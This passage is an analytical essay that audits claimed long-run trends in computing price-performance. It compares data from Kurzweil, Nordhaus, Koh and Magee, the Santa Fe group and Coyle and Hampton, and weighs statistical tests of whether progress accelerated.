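The first figure is 4.7 times the second, a difference of about four and a half years of progress at a two-year doubling time. Most of the gap comes from different ratings of the UNIVAC's speed. The machine stored numbers as pulses circulating through tubes of mercury, and the higher rating probably leaves out the wait for a number to come around. Both ratings are defensible, since the higher one describes the arithmetic circuits and the lower one describes how quickly the machine could add numbers it had to fetch.

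The mechanical machines are harder to rate, and their figures look less reliable. The list gives 30 seconds as the time a 1911 Monroe desk calculator took for an addition, while Nordhaus's clerk needs only seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers by hand. Four of the five mechanical machines are listed as slower than the clerk. Their times may include entering longer numbers, but the list includes no explanation of the times.

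If the Monroe was as fast as the 1909 Burroughs calculator that Nordhaus cites, which was about six times as fast as a clerk, its point would rise 26-fold. The gain from the Monroe to Zuse's second computer in 1939 would then shrink from about 150-fold to about sixfold, and the early part of the curve would be much flatter.

The Monroe's listed price of $35,000 is also strange. It is almost four times the price listed for the Hollerith tabulator, although desk calculators sold for hundreds of dollars. The figure may include years of an operator's wages, or it may be an error. At $350 and with the faster rating, the Monroe would deliver more computations per dollar than all three relay machines that came about thirty years later. Including an operator's wages would reduce that advantage, since a desk calculator needs constant attention.

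Rented machines raise a similar question. IBM leased its 701 computer instead of selling it, so the listed price of $230,000 must come from a conversion or estimate. Its successor, the 704, is listed at $1,994,000. The 704 added two and a half times as fast, but at these prices it offered less than a third as many additions per dollar. A conversion rule that tripled the 701's price would remove most of that apparent decline.

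Kurzweil's chart would show more progress since the 1940s if it rated machines by multiplication instead of addition. ENIAC took 0.2 milliseconds to add and 2.8 to multiply, so it could do 5,000 additions per second but only 357 multiplications. Moravec's mix of seven additions to one multiplication gives about 1,900 operations per second. Later processors multiply almost as fast as they add, so switching to multiplication would lower their ratings much less than ENIAC's. If every machine took 14 times as long to multiply as to add, the switch would lower every point equally and leave the curve's shape unchanged.

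Ignoring how many bits each machine's numbers have can also understate progress. On Kurzweil's list, the PDP-8 of 1965 has 1.6 times the price-performance of the VAX of 1979, from the same manufacturer, which would mean a decline over 14 years. But the PDP-8 worked with 12-bit numbers and the VAX with 32-bit numbers. Multiplying each rating by the number of bits puts the VAX ahead by a factor of 1.7, which is still a small gain for 14 years.

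Scaling every machine to $1,000 gives a fair measure of value for an organization that could keep the machine busy, but it doesn't show what a person with $1,000 could own. The list gives the UNIVAC I 1.43 calculations per second per $1,000, but a whole UNIVAC cost $5.8 million in 1998 dollars, and nobody could buy part of one. Under Grosch's law, a computer at a tenth of the price would have had only a hundredth of the power, so dividing by price overstates what a small budget could buy in that period. By 1977 the advantage had moved to small machines, at least by this measure. The Apple II had seven times the price-performance of the Cray-1, a $10 million supercomputer.

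The ratings of some later machines are also open to doubt. Kurzweil lists addition times of 156, 15.6 and 1.56 microseconds for the Intellec-8 of 1973, the Altair of 1975 and the IBM PC of 1982. These look more like one figure with its decimal point moved than three separate measurements. Tuomi says the IBM PC's processor needed 12 clock cycles for an average instruction. At its clock speed of 4.77 megahertz, that is about 400,000 instructions per second, compared with 641,000 additions per second on Kurzweil's list.

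A larger problem affects the claim that price-performance was doubling every year by the end of the century. The list gives 10 million additions per second for a 1993 Pentium computer and 100 million for a 1996 one. The first Pentiums ran at 60 megahertz or slightly more and could complete at least one addition per cycle, so 60 million is a more reasonable figure for 1993. Using it changes the doubling time between 1993 and 1998 from 0.96 years to 1.9 years. From the IBM PC to the last machine on the list, a 1998 Pentium II computer, price-performance doubled every 1.6 years, a figure that doesn't depend on the 1993 entry.

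## 2007: Nordhaus's independent reconstruction

The doubtful entries on Kurzweil's list would matter less if another researcher had found the same curve using better records. William Nordhaus came closest to attempting this. He covered 107 devices in a July 2001 draft, 187 in a March 2002 draft, and 253 in the finished 2007 study, five times as many as Kurzweil. Like Kurzweil, he found very fast progress after the Second World War, but he found almost none before it.

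### Starting from a clerk

Nordhaus estimated the speed of the clerk who scores 1 on his index from the Burroughs company's timings, Moravec's figures and his own tests. He also looked at the abacus. Japanese licensing examinations from the 1950s suggest that users with the lowest grade worked only about 10 percent faster than a clerk, while a champion was about four and a half times as fast. Desk calculators had evidently not advanced very far by 1946, the year of ENIAC. In a Tokyo contest that year, an abacus champion won four of five events against the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan.

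The index chains several measures of speed together, and small errors at each link could add up, so Nordhaus checked the two ends against each other. His colleague Ray Fair timed a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer, which took 315 seconds to do a trillion additions and 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications. Moravec's formula converts those times into a score of 470 billion, which is within about 15 percent of the 410 billion that the chained index gives the same computer.

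That check covers only arithmetic, and the estimated ratio of machine to human performance changed considerably between drafts. The VAX-11/780, a common reference computer from the late 1970s, scores about 60 million times as high as the clerk in the 2001 draft, 27 million times in the 2002 draft and 150 million times in the published study. The total gain since manual computing is therefore uncertain by a factor of about five. This uncertainty hardly affects growth rates among electronic computers.

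### Charging for the operator

Nordhaus's cost per calculation, unlike Kurzweil's measure, includes running costs, which for a desk calculator are mostly the operator's wages. In the 2002 draft, Nordhaus listed the cost of the equipment separately from the total, so it is possible to see how much the choice matters. The table gives costs in 1996 dollars per million operations. (The unit of work differs from the one he used in 2007, so the figures are comparable only with one another.)

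| Method | Year | Equipment only | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk by hand | 1890 | $0.76 | $16,400 |
| Burroughs Model 9 calculator | 1905 | $634 | $3,620 |
| Victor Model 110 adding machine | 1919 | $117 | $5,590 |
| Marchant Model M calculator | 1935 | $613 | $9,250 |
| ENIAC | 1946 | $62.50 | $65.30 |
| IBM 704 | 1956 | $2.88 | $3.10 |
| PDP-8 | 1965 | $0.08 | $0.45 |

If equipment is the only cost counted, a clerk with a dollar's worth of supplies delivers more computations per dollar than any computer on Nordhaus's list until 1956, when a Japanese laboratory completed a small transistor machine. By that measure, ENIAC is less than twice as good as a 1919 adding machine, but it is 86 times as good when wages are included. Most of the first electronic computers' advantage over desk calculators came from doing thousands of sums without a person entering each one, and a chart of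 speed per $1,000 of equipment omits that saving in labor.

Nordhaus also lowered his assumed depreciation rate from 30 percent a year in 2001 to 20 percent in 2002 and 10 percent in 2007, while keeping interest at 10 percent. The overall reduction halves the yearly cost of owning any machine, old or new, so it has little effect on growth rates. To adjust for inflation, he used the consumer price index in 2001 and the broader GDP price index afterward.

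Nordhaus also measured the cost of computing in hours of work instead of dollars. This compares the price of a computer's time with the price of a clerk's, either of which an employer can buy. It also avoids the circularity of adjusting computer prices with a general price index that includes computers, because their falling prices pull the index down.

### Between 1.7 and 76 trillion

In the abstract of his 2007 study, Nordhaus puts the improvement since manual computing at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, "depending upon the standard used". His results table gives slightly different figures of 2.05 trillion for speed, 7.1 trillion for calculations per dollar and 73 trillion for calculations per hour of wages, and he doesn't reconcile them with the abstract. Nearly all of the range comes from the choice among these three measures, which are related by simple arithmetic.

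By Nordhaus's definition, a clerk needs 278 hours to do a million standard calculations. At 1850 wages, about $1.65 an hour in 2006 dollars, the job costs $458. The computer he compares with the clerk is 2.05 trillion times as fast and finishes in half a microsecond. An hour of its time costs about 47 cents, less than a third of the clerk's wage, so computations per dollar rose by a factor of 7.1 trillion. Real wages also rose about tenfold between 1850 and 2006, so the number of computations an hour's pay could buy rose by a factor of 73 trillion.

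Nordhaus's figure of 7.1 trillion, the gain from a clerk with a pencil to a 2006 computer, is the closest to what Kurzweil measures, and it makes Kurzweil's total look too large. On Kurzweil's list, price-performance rises about 23 trillion-fold between 1900 and 1998, about three times Nordhaus's gain, in 58 fewer years. His low ratings for the mechanical machines explain the high total.

### The break around 1944

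To measure growth in each period, Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of cost per calculation and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that. The table shows his annual rates of decline in cost and the doubling times they imply for calculations per dollar. The rates are continuously compounded, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate. The last column gives the doubling time at the middle of each period on the double exponential that matches Kurzweil's stated rates.

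| Period | Fall in cost per year | Doubling time | Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 years | 3.0 years (in 1930) |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

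The two columns of doubling times disagree most before 1945. Nordhaus's estimate for that period has a standard error of one percentage point, so costs probably fell by no more than about 2.6 percent a year, which means computations per dollar doubled every 27 years at the fastest. Kurzweil reports a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, or about 10,000-fold growth. Nordhaus's line rises only about 12-fold over those forty years, nearly all of it after 1945.

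Poor data can't easily explain a gap this large. Estimates for the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three, but doubling every three years from 1910 to 1945 would multiply price-performance by more than 3,000. The best pre-war machines worked only 10 to 100 times as fast as a clerk, and each needed an operator.

Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers made 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, even though the newer machines did sums only a little more cheaply. This growth is easy to miss on a chart that plots one point per model.

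Nordhaus dated the break with a Chow test, which checks whether two separate lines fit the data better than one. The most likely year was 1944, although the data can't clearly distinguish it from nearby years. The test does not show that the change was abrupt, because a single straight line would also fit a smooth, upward-bending curve badly. Nordhaus did not compare his broken line with an accelerating curve. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* and other work later tested the curve's shape formally.

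His growth rates are still hard to fit with a double exponential. If the doubling time was 27 years in 1900, the shortest his pre-war data allow, and 1.5 years in 1950, it fell by a factor of about 18 in fifty years. A double exponential would require the same drop over the next fifty, so computations per dollar would have been doubling every month by 2000. A double exponential that accelerated more slowly could avoid this, but it would require much more progress before the war than Nordhaus found.

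The break also doesn't depend on Nordhaus's decision to count the operator's wages as a cost. On equipment cost alone, the Marchant calculator of 1935 was no better value than the Burroughs of 1905, while the IBM 704 of 1956 was more than 200 times better than the Marchant. Leaving out wages shrinks the gap between desk calculators and the earliest computers, but the trend is still flat before the war and steep after it.

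### Did each technology take over smoothly?

Kurzweil claims that the trend continued through each change of hardware. Nordhaus's data support this for some changes but not others. The table of devices in the 2002 draft helps test the claim because it includes old and new technologies from the same years, which Kurzweil's list mostly lacks.

Relay machines cost far more per operation than vacuum-tube machines of the same period, so the two technologies did not lie on one curve. The relay-based Harvard Mark II of 1948 cost about $4,100 per million operations, and a Bell Laboratories relay machine completed in 1947 cost $19,100. Among vacuum-tube machines, ENIAC cost $65 per million operations, although it was older than both relay machines, and the British EDSAC of 1949 cost $12. Knight's ratings show a similar gap, but they are not fully independent evidence because Nordhaus used some of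 Knight's work.

The change from tubes to transistors, by contrast, brought no obvious jump in price-performance. In 1961, a US Army computer called BRLESC, which Nordhaus classes as a vacuum-tube machine, cost $0.39 per million operations. The British Atlas, a transistor machine from the same year, cost $0.46, and a smaller German transistor computer cost $0.95. These figures support Nordhaus's description, in the 2001 draft, of progress after the move to modern computer designs as "virtually unbroken" through the later transitions.

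Kurzweil is right that the trend continued across changes of hardware, but only among electronic machines. The pre-war calculators and relay computers he uses to extend the pattern back to 1900 don't fit it.

### Did growth speed up after 1945?

Within the electronic era, Kurzweil's doubling time shrinks every decade, while Nordhaus's lengthens for forty years, from 1.5 years just after the war to 3.2 years in 1975–1985, and then drops below one year. Costs fell by an average of 37 percent a year between 1945 and 1980 and 64 percent a year afterward, so computations per dollar doubled every 1.9 years in the first period and every 1.1 years in the second. Growth was faster at the end than at the beginning, as Kurzweil says, but it did not accelerate steadily.

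The jump in 1985 is statistically very clear, but the slowdown is less certain because the change in slope in 1975 falls just short of the usual standard for significance. The slowdown appears in every version of the study, though at slightly different dates. In the 2002 draft, the doubling time rose from about 1.5 years in the 1950s to 2.7 years in the 1970s. Comparing the median machine of each decade in the 2007 study gives a milder slowdown, to about 2.4 years. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

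Nordhaus's treatment of running costs may have exaggerated both the slowdown and the recovery. In the 2001 draft's table of devices, a million calculations cost $0.60 on the Altair, a hobbyist's computer from 1975, and $0.0029 on the Apple II of 1977. That is a 200-fold improvement in two years, but the Apple was only 24 percent faster and cost more than half as much, so on equipment cost alone it delivered about twice as much computation per dollar. Subtracting interest and depreciation from the totals leaves running costs of about $137 an hour for the Altair and 13 cents for the Apple. Nordhaus seems to have charged the Altair for a staff, as if it were a large computer, and the Apple for little more than electricity.

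The same thing happens on a larger scale as personal computers, which have almost no hourly running costs, replace bigger machines with high running costs in the data. The cost per calculation then drops faster than the technology improved. The 2007 study also includes running costs, but its main text does not break them down by machine, so the size of the effect in that study is uncertain.

Still, the acceleration remains when running costs are excluded. By the 2001 draft's ratings, speed per dollar of equipment doubled every 3.5 years from the PDP-8 of 1965 to the IBM PC of 1982, then every 1.3 years from the IBM PC to a Dell of 2001. These comparisons use small machines throughout and exclude staff costs. But they rely on a single machine at each end, and the PDP-8 was unusually good value for its time.

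Estimates of how fast performance per dollar was growing by the end of the century depend on the test used. Nordhaus compared his index with everyday office programs that *PC World* magazine used to rate personal computers. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar rose by 52 percent a year on those programs and 62 percent on his index, doubling every 1.3 years instead of every 1.1. For the same 30 computers over the same eleven months, two sets of office tests showed growth of 24 and 38 percent a year. Nordhaus asked the publishers about the difference and got no explanation.

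Official price indexes show much slower progress. The US government's index for personal computers fell by 29 percent a year between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus's cost of computing fell by 58 percent a year between 1990 and 2002. He attributes part of the gap to the official method, which values a computer's components and does not test how fast it performs a task. The rest may arise because computers do more than compute. In late 2005, a $809 Dell contained a processor that sold for $218, and most of the remaining money went on items such as the disk drives, case and software. If computing accounted for all of the PDP-8's price but only a quarter of a 2005 computer's, the cost of computing would really have fallen by 48 percent a year instead of 45. That correction is too small to turn the post-war record into a smooth acceleration.

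### How independent are the data?

Nordhaus's first draft was not very independent. He drew heavily on Moravec's machine list and also used Kurzweil's, which he judged to be "largely derived from Moravec". Matched by name, 47 of Kurzweil's 49 machines are among the draft's 107 devices. The two missing are the Analytical Engine and the National-Ellis 3000, a 1928 accounting machine. The draft also repeats the suspicious addition times for the Intellec-8 and the Altair.

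Merging the lists also caused some double counting. The Harvard Mark I appears once under that name, dated 1942, and again in 1944 as the ASCC, IBM's name for the same machine. The second entry lists a cost per calculation 2.7 times as high as the first.

When Nordhaus asked Moravec and Kurzweil how they had rated the earliest machines, he got no useful answers. He and a research assistant, Eric Weese, then began tracing the figures to original sources. By the 2002 draft, they had found that some of Moravec's data was inaccurate and had set out to verify all of it.

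Some corrections were very large. In the 2001 draft, a 1907 machine called the Adding Tabulator performs about twice as many calculations per dollar as a clerk, and in the 2002 draft, 18 times as many. That change is nearly a factor of ten, or about ten years of progress at Kurzweil's rate for the period.

Some early figures remained unverified. Of the 19 machines in the 2002 table that date from before 1940, six have only a finished rating, with no word length or speed to support it. Nordhaus probably carried these ratings over from Moravec, since three of the six were machines he had been unable to trace the year before. They look far worse than the rest:

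- The six machines without supporting figures have a median cost of about $76,000 per million operations, and five of them cost more to use than a clerk.
- The other 13 have a median cost of about $5,600, and 11 of them cost less to use than a clerk.

A business would be unlikely to buy a calculator that made its sums more expensive, so the ratings without supporting figures are probably too low. Three of these machines, the Monroe calculator, the IBM Tabulator and the National-Ellis 3000, are also among the five mechanical entries on Kurzweil's list. The other two are the Analytical Engine and the Hollerith tabulator, and only the Hollerith comes from the better-documented group. The low starting point behind the pre-war rise in Kurzweil's curve therefore depends almost entirely on ratings that Nordhaus could not confirm and on a machine that nobody had built.

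Kurzweil lists the Monroe calculator at $35,000, while Nordhaus's 2002 table lists it at $35. The matching digits suggest that both figures come from the same number and that somebody misread thousands of dollars as dollars, or the reverse. Neither price looks right for a machine of that type, but $35 is much closer.

The 13 machines that remain after excluding the doubtful ones show no steady improvement between the 1890s and the 1930s. Their costs range from about $900 to $9,300 until 1935, and the two experimental machines of 1938 and 1939 cost more than that. The finding of very slow progress before the war therefore holds for the data that rely least on Moravec.

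For the years after 1945, Nordhaus had much better material. He took data up to 1961 largely from a US Army laboratory's detailed surveys of American computers' performance, and added Knight's ratings and a large collection that John McCallum compiled up to 2003. He evaluated later machines himself. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* lists the sources for Kurzweil's 2005 chart, which also include an army history of its early computers, so the two men's sources partly overlap. But researchers who use the same public record of a machine's speed are not copying each other's estimates.

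Kurzweil and Nordhaus also rated some of the same computers differently. Kurzweil lists a tenfold increase in speed between a Pentium computer of 1993 and one of 1996. In his 2001 draft, Nordhaus used test programs to rate the same two computers at 82 and 179 million instructions per second, so by his measure speed slightly more than doubled in three years. This adds to the doubts about Kurzweil's claim that price-performance was doubling annually by then.

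Nordhaus's study is best seen as a thorough audit that grew out of Moravec's list, with many machines added and many figures replaced. Nordhaus agrees with Moravec and Kurzweil that computing improved very quickly after the war, but this is partly because they used data on the same machines. Where he disagrees with them, about the pre-war years, his study is stronger evidence, because he began with their data and changed his figures only after checking them.

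### Extending the series to 2022

Nordhaus later shared his workbook with Coyle and Hampton, two economists at the University of Cambridge. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), they used his general approach to follow the cost of computing from 2000 to 2022. They matched processor chip prices with scores on the SPEC test programs and, like Nordhaus, fitted a line whose slope could change at set dates, in this case 2005 and 2015.

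They ran the comparison separately for throughput, the amount of work a chip can do when many tasks run at once, and for the time it takes to finish one task. The distinction matters because after about 2006 manufacturers could no longer raise clock speeds much and instead put several processing cores on each chip, which helps less with a single task than with many. The doubling times below are converted from their annual rates, which look misleadingly small next to Nordhaus's because they are in base-10 logarithms.

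| Measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, whole-number arithmetic | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Throughput, decimal arithmetic | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| Single task, whole-number arithmetic | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| Single task, decimal arithmetic | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | cost rose |

The throughput figures for 2000–2005 are close to Nordhaus's 1.1 years for 1995–2006, which is some evidence that the two series measure similar things. After that, progress slows on every measure. The single-task estimates are the least reliable, and the 12.5-year figure is not statistically distinguishable from no progress.

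The series does not directly continue Nordhaus's, because Coyle and Hampton priced chips rather than whole computers and the SPEC scores come mostly from high-end servers. Pandemic shortages also raised prices at the end of the period, although the slowdown had begun earlier. Coyle and Hampton found that costs fell faster for graphics processors, which many AI systems use, but that this decline also slowed after 2015. In 2007, Nordhaus had seen "no slackening of innovation" in computing. The slower growth in conventional processors begins almost exactly where his data end.

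## 2006 to 2014: statistical tests of the curve's shape

Nordhaus found that progress in computing sped up around the Second World War, but he did not test whether a smooth curve would describe the change as well as a break would. In 2006 Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled a series of machines long enough for such a test. In 2011 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Jessika Trancik and John Paul Gonzales, of the Santa Fe Institute, used it to formally compare four shapes, including Kurzweil's double exponential.

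### A straight line through 114 years

Koh and Magee wanted a measure of progress that would still apply as new devices replaced old ones. They classed technologies by function, such as storing, transporting or transforming information, and measured each function as an output divided by something engineers must economize on, such as cost, volume or time. For computing, they divided speed in MIPS by cost in 2004 dollars. The series runs from mechanical calculators through tube and transistor machines to personal computers and supercomputers. It has no separate category for relays, so it can't show the transition from relays to tubes.

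They fitted their trend only to record-setters, the machines that offered more computing per dollar than any before them. Anyone can apply that rule, which makes it better than Kurzweil's choice of "notable" machines. But it hides setbacks, because it excludes any machine that was worse value than an older one, so the series can only rise. It also makes the record depend on how many machines are in the sample. If machines of one period typically scatter by a factor of ten, the best of thirty will on average offer about 16 times as much computing per dollar as the best of three, even if the technology is the same. A record from a sparse pre-war sample is therefore probably too low, which exaggerates the growth that follows.

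*A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) restates the result and extends the method to batteries, engines and power lines. From 1890 to 2004, calculations per second per dollar grew by 30.9 percent a year, give or take 2.5 points. This is a doubling every 2.2 years if the rate compounds continuously, or every 2.6 if it compounds yearly. Kurzweil's list also averages a doubling every 2.2 years from its first machine to its last. The two series have roughly the same average growth rate but differ on whether that rate changed over time. The averages are similar partly because the series share data. AI Impacts traces most of Koh and Magee's computing figures to Moravec.

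Koh and Magee saw no sign that it did. They reported steady exponential progress, with no discontinuities even when one technology displaced another and no sign of leveling off. They explained this by the accumulation of knowledge. Each improvement starts from everything engineers already know, so the gain in a year is proportional to the level already reached:

dP/dt = k × P

The solution is an ordinary exponential. This matters for Kurzweil's theory, because his law of accelerating returns begins from nearly the same idea, that each advance helps to produce the next. Taken alone, that idea gives steady doubling. To get a falling doubling time, k itself has to rise, and that needs a further cause, such as more money or more engineers. (Koh and Magee allow that a new technology drawing on a different stock of knowledge could change the rate.)

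In Koh and Magee's energy data, mechanical transmission of power by ropes, belts and shafts improved by 0.7 percent a year, while electrical transmission improved by 13.2 percent. They concede in a footnote that the arrival of electricity brought a significant change in slope and perhaps a modest jump. The arrival of electronics may have had the same effect on calculation.

Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, used the long record to argue that Moore's law is not a self-fulfilling prophecy. He counted more than 40 technologies with long exponential trends, at rates from about 1 to 45 percent a year, and Moore's was the only one that anybody had predicted. Moore's forecast also continued a trend that had already run through seven powers of ten. This is a persuasive case against the prophecy explanation, but the figures fit poorly with a constant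 rate. Magee put the improvement in integrated circuits from 1965 to 2004 at about another seven powers of ten. If the first seven took the 75 years from 1890, the doubling time fell from 3.2 years to 1.7.

### Why a good fit proves little

The straight line fits Koh and Magee's computing series with an R² of 0.95, which means that it accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the logarithm of price-performance. The remaining 5 percent is still large, because price-performance rose by 13 to 15 powers of ten on their trend. If the machines were spread evenly over the period, they would typically differ from the line by a factor of eight to ten, or more than seven years of progress at the average rate. The typical difference would be somewhat smaller if the machines were concentrated in the later decades.

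A straight line also fits a double exponential well. For a curve that matches Kurzweil's stated doubling times and has no scatter, a straight-line fit from 1890 to 2004 again has an R² of 0.95. The same R² can therefore come from steady growth with large scatter or from accelerating growth with none, so it can't be used to choose between Koh and Magee's account and Kurzweil's.

The R² and the margin of error together imply that the series contains about 35 machines, which is a small sample for a century in which the technology changed several times.

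### How the Santa Fe group tested for a bend

Koh and Magee used ordinary linear regression, which assumes that the logarithm of performance follows a straight line and that each machine's distance from the line is independent of the others'. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports that the residuals violated both assumptions in all six of Koh and Magee's series, which cover storage and communication as well as computing. Nagy and his co-authors used the same data, except for one faulty entry for a 2001 server, and built a model without either assumption.

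To allow for a bend, they used a family of curves with one extra constant, λ:

P(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential with growth rate β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is negative and slower if it is positive. Testing whether progress accelerated therefore means estimating λ, and the test rejects exponential growth in favor of acceleration if the plausible range for λ lies wholly below zero.

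The constant has a simple meaning. On these curves the doubling time at any moment is

0.693 × (1 + λ(α + βt)) ÷ β

which is a straight line in t. With λ below zero, the doubling time shrinks by the same number of years every year until it reaches zero, at which point performance is infinite. Kurzweil's double exponential never gets to that point.

The two curves are hard to tell apart using Kurzweil's own figures. If the doubling time fell in a straight line between his values for 1930 and 2001, it was 2.2 years in 1958 and would reach zero around 2036. A double exponential gives 1.9 years for 1958. Kurzweil reported a doubling time of two years for that period, which is between these two values.

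The second change concerned the scatter. Machines built close together tend to lie on the same side of a trend, since their designers used the same components and methods. Treating them as independent evidence makes a result look more certain than it is, and a run of good machines late in a series can pass for a bend. The Santa Fe model lets the residuals of two machines be related, with the relation fading as the years between them increase:

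covariance = σ² × e^(−|t − t′|/ρ)

Here σ is the typical size of a residual and ρ sets how fast the correlation between residuals fades with time. If ρ were ten years, the residuals of machines one year apart would have a correlation of 0.90, and those of machines ten years apart 0.37. The group tried three other forms and kept this one because it fitted best. Allowing for correlation makes acceleration harder to establish, because a long run of related residuals can account for part of an apparent bend.

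The exponential still did not fit, because λ was below zero by a statistically significant margin in all six series. The doubling times for computing speed and for speed per dollar therefore both fell. This is the best formal support for Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate rose, and it contradicts Koh and Magee's interpretation of their own data.

The estimated dates at which performance would become infinite were far too uncertain to use. In *The singularity as a phase transition* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales argue that such a date should not be taken literally in any case. The formula can't hold beyond that date, so the process must change before then. Their example is a 1960 paper that fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth left that path long before that date. Kurzweil had derived similar curves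 in an appendix to his 2005 book and rejected them because infinite knowledge seemed impossible with finite resources. Nagy and colleagues consider that a poor reason to reject a curve as a description of the past.

The Santa Fe group also offered a reason why λ might be negative. Suppose an innovation arrives only when the last of many separate requirements is met. The probability distribution of that arrival time nearly always approaches one of three forms. If all the requirements are sure to be met by some date, the group's assumptions about cost imply faster-than-exponential growth. If there is no such date, they imply exponential or slower growth, depending on how likely very long delays are. The derivation assumes that a technology's unit cost at any time depends only on the probability that the innovation has arrived by then, and the computing record contains no test of that assumption.

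### A smooth curve against a broken line

Rejecting the exponential doesn't establish a smooth curve. The Santa Fe group compared the two by fitting four models to each series, treating scatter the same way in all four.

| Model | Logarithm of performance | Doubling time | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | α + βt | Constant | 4 |
| Power function | (1/λ) × log(1 + λ(α + βt)) | Falls by the same number of years each year | 5 |
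| Double exponential | ζ + e^(η + θt) | Falls by the same percentage each year | 5 |
| Broken line | α + βt, plus γ(t − τ) after year τ | Changes once, in year τ | 6 |

The counts include the two constants that describe the scatter. The year of the break in the broken line comes from fitting the data, which answers Jurvetson's worry that people can tell any story they like by picking the segments themselves.

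More constants always allow a closer fit, so the group ranked the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = (number of constants) × log(number of points) − 2 × log(likelihood)

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. A lower score is better, and with 35 data points, each extra constant adds about 3.6 to the score. The broken line therefore beats the power function only if it makes the data about six times as probable.

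The broken line scored better than the power function in five of the six series, including computing speed and speed per dollar. The exception was bandwidth. Kurzweil's double exponential scored worse in four of the six than the power function, which he had considered and dismissed. It came third overall, behind the broken line and the power function.

The margins were small, and the group did not think they justified a ranking. I would discount the broken line's lead further, because trying every possible break year gives a model more chances to fit by luck than a single extra constant suggests.

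Nagy and his co-authors distrusted the broken line as a forecasting tool because a model that allows two trends gives no reason to exclude a third. Unlike Nordhaus, they did not treat their break years as technological revolutions. They could not rule out that the double exponential would predict best. All the fitted curves lie close together within the historical period and diverge widely only when extended beyond it.

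None of the four models allows for a sudden jump in level. The two halves of the broken line have to meet, so the test could detect a change of slope but not a gap like the fortyfold one between ENIAC and the Bell relay machine in Knight's figures. The group also allowed for no more than one break, although Gray had interpreted the record in *What Next?* as three separate growth curves, the first doubling every seven years from 1890 to 1960. At that pace, price-performance would have risen about 50-fold between 1910 and 1950, far less than Kurzweil reported but more than Nordhaus found.

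Kurzweil's claim that the trend ran smoothly through each change of hardware therefore went untested. If anything, the correlated residuals count against the claim, because a trend that rippled around the fitted curve would produce runs of machines on the same side of it.

Later work has not reached a consensus that improvement accelerates. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) describes a consistent body of evidence that individual technologies improve at constant yearly rates, citing Nordhaus as well as Koh and Magee. Nordhaus's findings are odd support for a constant rate, because he found a wartime break in the trend and large differences between decades.

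Progress may also depend on cumulative production rather than time. Wright's law holds that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. An outside engineer quoted by MIT News said that it fitted past data as well as Moore's law did in a 2013 study by Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and others. The two laws make the same predictions when production grows exponentially, but if production starts doubling more quickly, Wright's law predicts faster progress without any change in how engineers learn. Prices in one chip-industry series in Magee's slides fall by 35 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. At that rate, prices halve every 3.2 years if cumulative production doubles every two years, and every 1.6 years if it doubles annually.

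Pre-war calculators don't fit this explanation well. If costs had fallen with output at the chip industry's rate, Nordhaus's estimate of output growth between the 1890s and the 1910s would imply about a 19-fold drop in costs, far more than they actually fell.

### Modis and the S-curve

The physicist Theodore Modis objected to Kurzweil on different grounds. Growth in a finite world, he argued, follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises toward a ceiling, and the early part of such a curve looks exponential. In symbols, with L as the ceiling:

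dP/dt = k × P × (1 − P/L)

While P is far below the ceiling L, the last factor is almost exactly 1 and growth is exponential. The growth rate is still 99 percent of its original value when P reaches 1 percent of the ceiling, but only half when P reaches half the ceiling. If price-performance started out doubling every two years, it would go from the first point to the second in only about 13 years. With residuals of a factor of several, nobody looking at the chart at the first point could predict the slowdown.

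This is a sound warning about forecasts, but a single logistic curve can't describe the past century of computing. Its growth rate always falls, so it bends downward on a logarithmic chart, while the data bend upward. Early attempts to estimate the ceiling have also failed. Magee fitted a logistic curve to Moore's original data and got a maximum of fewer than 10,000 components per chip, but by 2008 chips had about a billion.

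Kurzweil's answer is his chain of S-curves, in which a new technology takes over when the old one's curve flattens. By the same reasoning, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* attributes the slower growth found in recent studies to their focus on a single technology, the graphics processor, late in its S-curve. According to the post, the long trend could still end if no successor appears.

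Koh and Magee's results support part of this answer. In their data, individual approaches such as alternating-current power lines leveled off while the function they served kept improving. But Koh and Magee could not tell whether an old technology stalls because it has reached its limits, as Kurzweil supposes, or because engineers have left it for a newer one.

Another problem is that Kurzweil's takeover argument explains why growth might continue but not why its rate would increase. A chain of S-curves that each give the same gain over the same number of years adds up to an ordinary exponential with ripples. For the growth rate to increase, each new technology has to bring a larger gain or take less time than the last.

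### The reviews of 2008 and 2014

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom needed hardware trends for their roadmap to whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer. They used John McCallum's table *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*. The table starts in the year Nordhaus identified as the most likely break in the trend, so it covers only the electronic era.

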